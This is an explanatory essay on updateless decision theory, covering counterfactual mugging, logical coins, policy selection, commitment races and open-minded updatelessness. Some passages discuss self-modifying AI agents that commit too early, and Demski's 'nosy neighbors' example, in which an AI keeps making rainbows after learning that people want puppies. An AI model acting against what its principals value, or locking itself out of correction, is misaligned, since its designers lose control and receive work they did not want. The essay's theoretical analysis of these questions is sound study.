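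The agent's starting beliefs are less arbitrary if it knew about Omega in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested imagining a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this kind. Someone who grew up there would have known for years what Omega does and would have had no particular reason to believe in No-mega. Paying would be the best policy according to beliefs they actually held. In Nesov's own version, Omega turns up without warning, so the agent never held such beliefs.

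The agent may also never have thought of No-mega, in which case its prior leaves No-mega out rather than giving it a low probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should revise its prior to include it, then reassess its commitments using the revised prior. This differs from ordinary updating because hearing about No-mega isn't evidence that No-mega exists. The agent asks what it should have believed at the start if it had thought of everything it can think of now. If the revised prior makes No-mega more than half as likely as Omega, the agent should stop being willing to pay.

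### What the designers already know

Wyeth returned to the question later in 2025 from an agent designer's point of view. Suppose engineers know that a coin landed tails, but build an updateless agent whose prior gives heads a probability of one half. Whenever Omega asks for $100 over that coin, the agent will pay, even though the engineers knew before switching it on that they would get nothing in return. Wyeth describes this as a tax paid to universes that the designers know are not their own. A broad prior includes many such universes, so the tax could be large.

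Wyeth therefore thinks designers should want an agent to update at least until it knows more than they do, and only then to commit. An agent that became updateless too early would probably never become very capable. If it did succeed because its prior happened to be good enough, Wyeth would still count it as an alignment failure, meaning it wouldn't be doing what its designers wanted.

A common argument for building updateless agents from the start is that an updating agent would rewrite itself to be updateless anyway. Wyeth accepts that it would, but only for future decisions. However, a new agent has learned almost nothing, so it could commit itself too early. Wyeth suggests either preventing it from rewriting itself until it knows about as much as people do, or designing it so that it doesn't want to. It might have a prior that makes it wary of changing itself, or trust only its designers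 to make changes.

This is a strong argument against using the beliefs an agent would have before seeing any evidence, but it doesn't show that agents should refuse to pay in general. If Omega tosses a new coin after the agent has learned what its designers know, neither the agent nor the designers can foresee the result, and paying is the better policy given the beliefs of either.

It also assumes that the designers judge the agent by their current beliefs, which an updateless designer wouldn't do. Such a designer might be happy to build an agent that pays even when they both know the coin landed tails. Wyeth replies that the designer and the agent would then need almost identical priors, and doubts that there is a single correct prior for both to use. That makes the early starting point risky even for designers who like the theory.

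Wyeth similarly advises people to be updateless with respect to fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they decide. By this standard, someone who decided before learning the result of the toss would pay, but someone who first considers the matter when Omega asks, as Nesov's agent may, should keep the $100.

### Many demands on one toss

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case that makes it harder to keep using an old prior. Omega asks for $100, and you pay. A week later it asks again, explaining that it is still using the same coin toss. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails.

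Each payment is as good as the first when judged by the prior from before the toss, so an updateless agent that values every dollar equally never stops paying. After 100 weeks you have lost $10,000, and your counterpart on heads would have gained $1 million. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then, having given up so much for a heads world "that never was".

Several readers didn't share the feeling. One commenter was content to pay $100 a week for the next fifty years, losing $260,000 on tails in exchange for gaining $26 million on heads. Another thought the case was no different from Omega turning up once and asking for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already have the intuition. The readers have a good point, since the agent learns nothing relevant between the first week and the hundredth. If it was right to ignore that the coin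 landed tails in week 1, the passing of time doesn't seem to make it wrong.

Demski's stronger example is Lizard World, which works much like No-mega. An agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the rewards are large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega because refusing is part of the policy the lizards reward, even though it knows it will never meet them. Demski argues that agents need broad priors to learn, but that a broad prior is likely to contain worlds like this. One reader objected that lizards who reward an action may be balanced by others who punish it. Demski agreed that the original claim was too strong, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

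Demski describes *Eventual Learning* as one possible remedy. At any time t the agent is updateless, but it uses the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time f(t). Because f(t) grows without limit, every fact eventually becomes part of the starting beliefs. Suppose the starting point is always 52 weeks behind. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays Omega for the first year, then accepts the result and stops. This policy loses $5,200 on tails and gains $520,000 on heads. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would go on paying, because each result would be too recent to be part of its starting beliefs.

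This gives sensible-looking behaviour, but before the toss the agent would want to bind itself not to stop paying, because it would expect to gain another $4,950 from every further week of payments. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection and answers that nobody has proved that ordinary updateless agents would want to keep their own decision rule either. If a person can see that a broad prior is full of nonsense, a rational agent that has one may see it too. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why the delay should be a year instead of a day or a century.

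Demski also considers treating the heads and tails branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will ask five times, you have $500, and you choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two branches.

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
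| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best number is two. But an ordinary updateless agent would also stop at two if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth, because maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms. The agent stops because it is running out of money, and it doesn't need to change its prior to stop. The bargain also depends on Demski's assumption that both branches would be left with nothing if they failed to agree. If each would instead keep its $500, the tails branch could only lose by paying, so it would have no reason to bargain. Demski acknowledges that the tails branch gains nothing from the deal, and suggests that paying Omega might be part of a larger bargain.

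Demski's later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of policy as a bargain among them, with updating as the fallback. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. Whether it pays in Nesov's problem therefore depends on how one divides the prior. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average under it. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under tails, which rules out the policy unless it makes up that loss under tails elsewhere.

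## Mathematical coins and the cost of committing early

In every version of the problem so far, the agent could learn how the coin landed only from Omega or from other evidence about the world. But an agent can work out a mathematical fact just by thinking. If Omega uses such a fact instead of a coin, we have to specify both what the agent had observed at its starting point and how much it had thought.

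### A digit of pi

Nesov proposed this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. An even digit corresponds to tails. Someone who doesn't know the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying has the usual expected value of $4,950.

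A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd, so there is no possible world in which the agent collects the $10,000. An agent following Dai's theory doesn't update on its observations, but it can still calculate, so it can discover this without new evidence. If the world program contains an instruction to compute the digit, an agent with enough time will compute it and find that the program always reaches the even branch. It would then conclude that paying only costs $100 and refuse, without having updated on anything Omega said.

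(One can avoid this by treating the position of the digit as the random element, as Nesov noted. If Omega could as easily have picked the 10,001st digit, which is 5, then the $10,000 branch is an ordinary possibility and the case is a coin toss again.)

Omega's prediction is also harder to define. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega must decide whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. An agent might try to get the reward without ever paying by following the rule "pay if the digit is odd", since Omega asks for money only when the digit is even. If Omega ran this agent's program, the program would compute the digit and output "pay". Nesov's Omega instead performs "surgery" on the program. It replaces the test for oddness with the answer "false", runs the altered program, and finds that the agent keeps its money.

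Dai asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could compute what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that changing a fact in a counterfactual gets harder the more that fact is entangled with everything else the agent knows. Dai concluded that these questions have no objective answer, so the result depends on how each Omega works. An agent that expected a particular Omega would want to rewrite itself to suit that Omega's methods, and no decision rule could be reflectively consistent across all such problems.

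The milder question of what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even has an objective answer, because Omega can run the agent on that message whether or not it is true. But an agent that checks the digit for itself will find out if the message is false.

### Writing a program that will know the answer

To someone who has worked out the digit, paying feels like handing over $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying anyway. An AI has to write a program that will later face Omega. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. For this encounter, the AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. Choosing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one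 half will take that bet, so it will write a program that pays even when the answer is obvious to the program.

An agent is in much the same position towards its later self. To be reflectively consistent, it seems to need a permanent prior over mathematical statements, and must keep giving weight to the odd case even after proving it impossible.

Researchers discussed the problem at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit with a "smart" one that finds it obvious. The stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse, but a stupid agent would write a smart agent that pays.

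The participants didn't want an agent that was simply ignorant of pi. Suppose someone offers $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and charges $100 for a wrong answer. Guessing is worth $0 on average and calculating is worth $100, so the agent should calculate. The participants' solution, borrowed from a later version of Dai's theory, has the ignorant agent choose which program to run next instead of choosing an action. One available program is "calculate the digit and use it for straight bets, but pay Omega regardless".

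The workshop participants found the prior harder to construct. It has to give weight both to arithmetic plus the assumption that the digit is even and to arithmetic plus the assumption that it is odd. One of these theories contains a contradiction, so every statement can be proved from it. The participants proposed sampling proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on length. If short proofs are much more likely to be chosen and any proof of the contradiction is very long, the sample will rarely include one, and the false theory will usually give sensible answers.

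An agent doesn't gain this kind of uncertainty by going back to its earliest beliefs. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a prior that favours short descriptions already contains the digits of pi, because a short program generates them all. A sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. An agent with such a prior could be unsure about nearly everything in the world and still be confident about pi.

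### A model with short, medium and long proofs

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a small model for checking what an ignorant agent would do. The agent and Omega both reason by searching for proofs, but one can search further than the other.

- The agent considers only short proofs.
- Omega considers proofs of medium length, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. The agent has a short proof that Omega can do this.
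- Settling how the coin landed takes a long proof, which neither of them can find.

On tails, the agent loses $100 if it pays. On heads, it gets $10,000 if Omega finds a medium-length proof of the statement "if the coin is tails, the agent pays". Otherwise no money changes hands. The agent looks for short proofs of what each action would yield on heads and on tails, adds the two amounts, and takes the action with the highest total it has found.

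Paying is easy to evaluate. If the agent pays, Omega can prove this by simulating the agent, and a proof of "the agent pays" is also a proof of "if the coin is tails, the agent pays". So paying yields −$100 on tails and $10,000 on heads, a total of $9,900.

Refusing could do better than paying only if Omega also gave a refusing agent the $10,000 on heads, for a total of $10,000. To do that, Omega would need a medium proof of "if the coin is tails, the agent pays". But if the agent refuses, Omega can also prove by simulation that it doesn't pay. These two statements imply that the coin isn't tails, so Omega would have a medium proof of how the coin landed, which by assumption doesn't exist. The agent therefore finds no higher total for refusing, so it pays.

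The commenter first saw this as a victory for updateless choice, then noticed a large flaw. The agent doesn't know that the coin is hard; we know only because we assumed it. For all the agent can prove, Omega might have a medium proof that the coin is heads. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so Omega could then prove "if the coin is tails, the agent pays" about every agent, and would reward even those that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would at least have to prove that no medium proof leads to a contradiction, since Omega could prove anything from a contradiction, and an agent limited to short proofs can't do that.

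So the agent never learns what refusing would yield. It pays because it has found a total for paying but none for refusing, which is much less impressive than comparing the two.

An agent that can settle for probabilities is better off. One reply suggested that it could judge a coin to be hard from experience, or from the assumptions behind cryptography. It needn't be very sure, either. Let e be the probability that Omega can prove the coin is heads, given that it is. Paying makes a difference on heads only when Omega can't prove this, so with even odds it is the better policy if

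(1 − e) × $10,000 > $100,

which holds as long as e is below 99%.

### The second prime is 4

An agent that always pays when the coin is mathematical would be easy to exploit. Another commenter in the thread imagined an Omega that asks you for $1 and says it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would otherwise have given it the $1.

The second prime is 3. The payoffs are in the same ratio as in the standard problem, so paying is the better policy only if your prior probability for "the second prime is 4" was above 1 in 101. Hardly anyone who knows what a prime is has ever been that unsure. The commenter at first thought the agent should pay if *Omega* had been unsure when choosing the question. Someone replied that this would mean giving up real money for the sake of a world you never thought likely, and called such an Omega "a cheapskate not worth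 dealing with". The commenter then changed their mind and favored refusing.

How Omega picks its questions still matters. If it searches for complicated false statements and promises a reward if they are true, nobody will ever collect, and you should refuse even when you can't tell that a particular statement is false. If it is equally likely to pick true statements, paying even when the statement is obviously false may be part of a policy that does well on average. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* recommends asking why Omega used the number it did. An unknown digit of pi is about equally likely to be odd or even, but the first digit of a huge tower of exponents follows Benford's law, so it is odd about 61% of the time. Omega could remove much of the suspicion by having you name a position in pi before it explains the game.

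### Choosing a policy after a little thought

These cases suggest that an agent should think enough to recognise a cheapskate but not enough to work out the digit. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns this into a procedure. It uses *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. The market's prices serve as the probabilities, and they improve the longer it runs. The agent runs the market briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy, a program that turns later prices into an action. It then runs the market for longer and takes the action the policy prescribes.

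Suppose the agent chooses its policy after a minute and acts after an hour. If the digit takes half an hour to compute, the agent will choose to pay while it is still unsure of the answer, and will hand over the $100 after it knows. It can still use the digit in any other decision. If the digit takes only thirty seconds to compute, the agent will know the answer when it chooses its policy, and will choose to refuse.

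Choosing sooner would help, but an agent that chooses too soon may choose badly. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about its early prices. After one second, the market might give "the second prime is 4" a probability of 5%. An agent that fixed its policy then would expect to gain about $4 from the cheapskate's offer, and would keep paying long after it had learned that 4 isn't prime.

There may be no good stopping point in between. Demski asks how many rules of thumb about primes an agent should use if the "coin" is whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size are prime.

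| What the agent knows when it chooses | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | 1.30% | $32 |
| It is also not a multiple of 5 | 1.63% | $64 |
| It is the product of two smaller numbers | 0% | −$100 |

As the agent learns more, it goes from refusing to paying and back to refusing. Each row is a state of knowledge that a sensible agent passes through, and nothing in the problem determines which one is the starting point.

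Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that offers no insight into when to stop thinking and choose a policy, but says it handles more problems than any other hack, including a slow predictor that the agent can out-think. It probably fails in a case called Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its occasional experiments to test its beliefs. Demski sketches a proof that leads the agent never to cross except as an experiment. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the agent's discovery of this proof.

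One reader suggested adding a still earlier stage, at which the agent decides how to use the early beliefs. Martín Soto answered that extra stages better protect the agent from learning too much, but leave the decision to a version of the agent that knows less. The agent can know where to stop only if it has thought about the question at length, in which case it has already learned too much, or if it happened to start with a suitable prior. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable.

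### Learning and commitment

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) extends the point from digits of pi to information of every kind. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can respond better when the fact matters, which is the benefit Good's theorem describes. But others may foresee that dependence and exploit it. An updateless agent can still learn the fact, but it has to decide beforehand which of its actions should depend on it. If it knew it would need the digit of pi only on a quiz show, it could plan to use it only there. For most facts, an agent doesn't know in advance where it will need them, and agents with different priors will make different guesses.

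The game of Chicken shows what is at stake. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob swerves | Bob keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice keeps going | 3, 1 | −7, −7 |

Suppose Bob moves first, after predicting perfectly how Alice will respond. If she would swerve when she sees him keep going, he keeps going and she gets 1. If she would keep going whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 3. Alice does better if her action doesn't depend on Bob's, even though she can see what he has done. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post that Macé and colleagues quote, compares this to winning by throwing out one's steering wheel.

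Bob may have the same idea. Suppose each driver can commit to keep going before learning anything about the other. A driver who hasn't committed yields to one who has, and two uncommitted drivers both swerve. If Alice thinks Bob has committed with probability c, committing is worth 3 − 10c to her and waiting is worth 2 − c, so she should commit if c is below 1/9. If each driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has committed, both will commit and get −7, even though each made the right choice given their own prior.

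Thinking first might save them, but each has a reason not to. If Alice works out that Bob has already committed, her best reply is to swerve, and Bob may be relying on that. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski says two updateless agents in this position are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An updateless agent can coordinate with other versions of itself because they all start from the same prior. Alice and Bob may not share a prior, and if each refuses to look at any evidence, neither can learn what the other's prior is.

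Some people expect very intelligent AI systems to avoid these crashes, and Soto was writing partly in response to them. Greater intelligence makes many tasks easier, but Soto compares avoiding crashes to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve because the copy improves too. Better reasoners can find better ways to cooperate, but also to extract a little more from each other. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence will prevent the crashes, but Soto still thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, though for reasons that depend on how particular agents happen to reason.

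### Staying open to new possibilities

Someone who commits early has probably also overlooked some possibility. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, a proposal meant for this situation, an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. Macé and colleagues contrast it with a *closed-minded* version, in which the agent sticks to its original plan. A closed-minded agent may be unable to proceed, for instance if its plan calls for a move that turns out to be against the rules.

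The main example is a game of Chicken against a predictor, Bob. Suppose Alice plans to keep going because she assumes that Bob will foresee this and swerve. To her surprise, he keeps going. It now occurs to her that some drivers are reckless and never swerve, whatever they predict. An open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have considered this possibility at the start, and which policy would have been best given that probability.

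| If Bob keeps going, Alice | Against an ordinary Bob | Against a reckless Bob | Average if 10% are reckless | Average if 30% are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 3 | −7 | 2 | 0 |
| Swerves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 10% she should hold her course, just as a closed-minded Alice would. At 30% she should swerve.

But an ordinary Bob can take advantage of this. If he knows that Alice will think of reckless drivers and swerve when she sees him keep going, he will keep going, and she will get 1 instead of the 3 a closed-minded Alice would have got. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the policy. That seems right in the 30% case, since by Alice's revised beliefs, immunity would lower her average payoff by a point.

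Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off and is only a way to explore which partial commitments look good. A commenter replied that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, the theory can recommend that the agent close its mind, and that if it knows of none, assuming one exists would be arbitrary. This answers the charge that open-mindedness is reckless, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob if both have already committed.

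Demski defends open-mindedness for a different reason, which is that we don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose engineers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and a powerful AI could work out which is correct. They would want the AI to accept the answer and drop the other candidate. Demski thinks we should treat our own uncertainty about our prior the same way.

One reader doubted that this requires departing from ordinary updateless choice. Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will find out which. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value them, and puppies, which are harder to make, are worth 90 if people value them instead. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth 50, so an updateless AI will respond to what it learns.

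Demski replied that this changes if the candidates are "nosy neighbors", meaning that each also cares about what happens in the world where the other is correct. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if rainbows are what matters and nothing if they aren't, for an average of 100. Making what people value in each world is still worth 95, so the AI would make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. This gives designers a good reason to avoid a fixed prior that contains such hypotheses, though the exchange doesn't show how common they would be.

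### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed another compromise, in which an agent updates on everything it computes and nothing it observes. Such an agent would pay when the mugging uses an ordinary coin, and would take only box B when it can see that box B is full. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not need to rush into commitments. But it would refuse to pay when the mugging depends on a digit of pi that it has already computed. The commenter accepted that loss because mathematical muggings seem rare, and an agent that expected one could make special arrangements beforehand.

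Soto first objected, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. If an agent reads the digit of pi off a pocket calculator, it has observed something about the world, so it should pay. But if engineers build the same chip into the agent, reading the result becomes part of a calculation, so it should refuse. The commenter saw nothing unclear in this, since one can define computation as whatever the agent does internally. This rule is definite, but it makes a $100 decision depend on where the chip is.

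Soto's other objection is more serious. An agent that updates on its own reasoning will swerve in Chicken as soon as it works out that its opponent won't. Nobody would exploit this if everyone followed the rule, but an agent that breaks it can profit from those that don't. Special arrangements help only if the agent makes them before thinking much about its opponents, when it may choose bad ones.

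Demski was drawn to the same compromise in 2019, writing that it still seemed worth being updateless about empirical uncertainty but not about logical uncertainty, but was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. An agent that mostly meets ordinary coins and honest predictors loses little under this rule, which is much easier to follow than one that requires choosing a policy at exactly the right moment.

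### Being wrong about mathematics

Wyeth's criticism in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* is strongest here. Wyeth would not build a robot that commits itself to its early mathematical beliefs. An agent can usually correct mistaken beliefs about the world, but one that makes this commitment may never abandon a bad plan, solely because of an early mathematical mistake. It might continue even after recognizing the mistake, since its early beliefs would still determine how it used that knowledge.

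Wyeth's alternative is Son of EDT, the agent that an EDT agent would turn itself into. Its commitments depend on the mathematics it knows when it makes them, so it would commit to paying when the coin is a digit it hasn't computed, but refuse if it had already computed the digit. Like any new agent that can rewrite itself, it may commit too early. But it may have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that rewriting itself is worthwhile, and by then its mathematical beliefs should be better. Wyeth admits that this isn't a clean theory, because the agent might go through a series of increasingly strange modifications.

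Defenders of updateless choice have long assumed that updateless agents would not choose to modify themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs of this for several versions of UDT. Researchers call such proofs *tiling* results because they show that an agent keeps its properties over time. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which builds on this work, the theorem is that an agent using Dai's first version of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient.

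A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, including every digit of pi. It therefore faces no mathematical coins, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases that cause the trouble. The follow-up work replaces omniscience with a condition on how the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Another of the theorem's assumptions then holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent keeps learning. This is encouraging for an agent that will make a long series of decisions. But the average can shrink to zero even if some early errors are large, so the result offers little assurance to an agent that makes a single irreversible commitment at the start.
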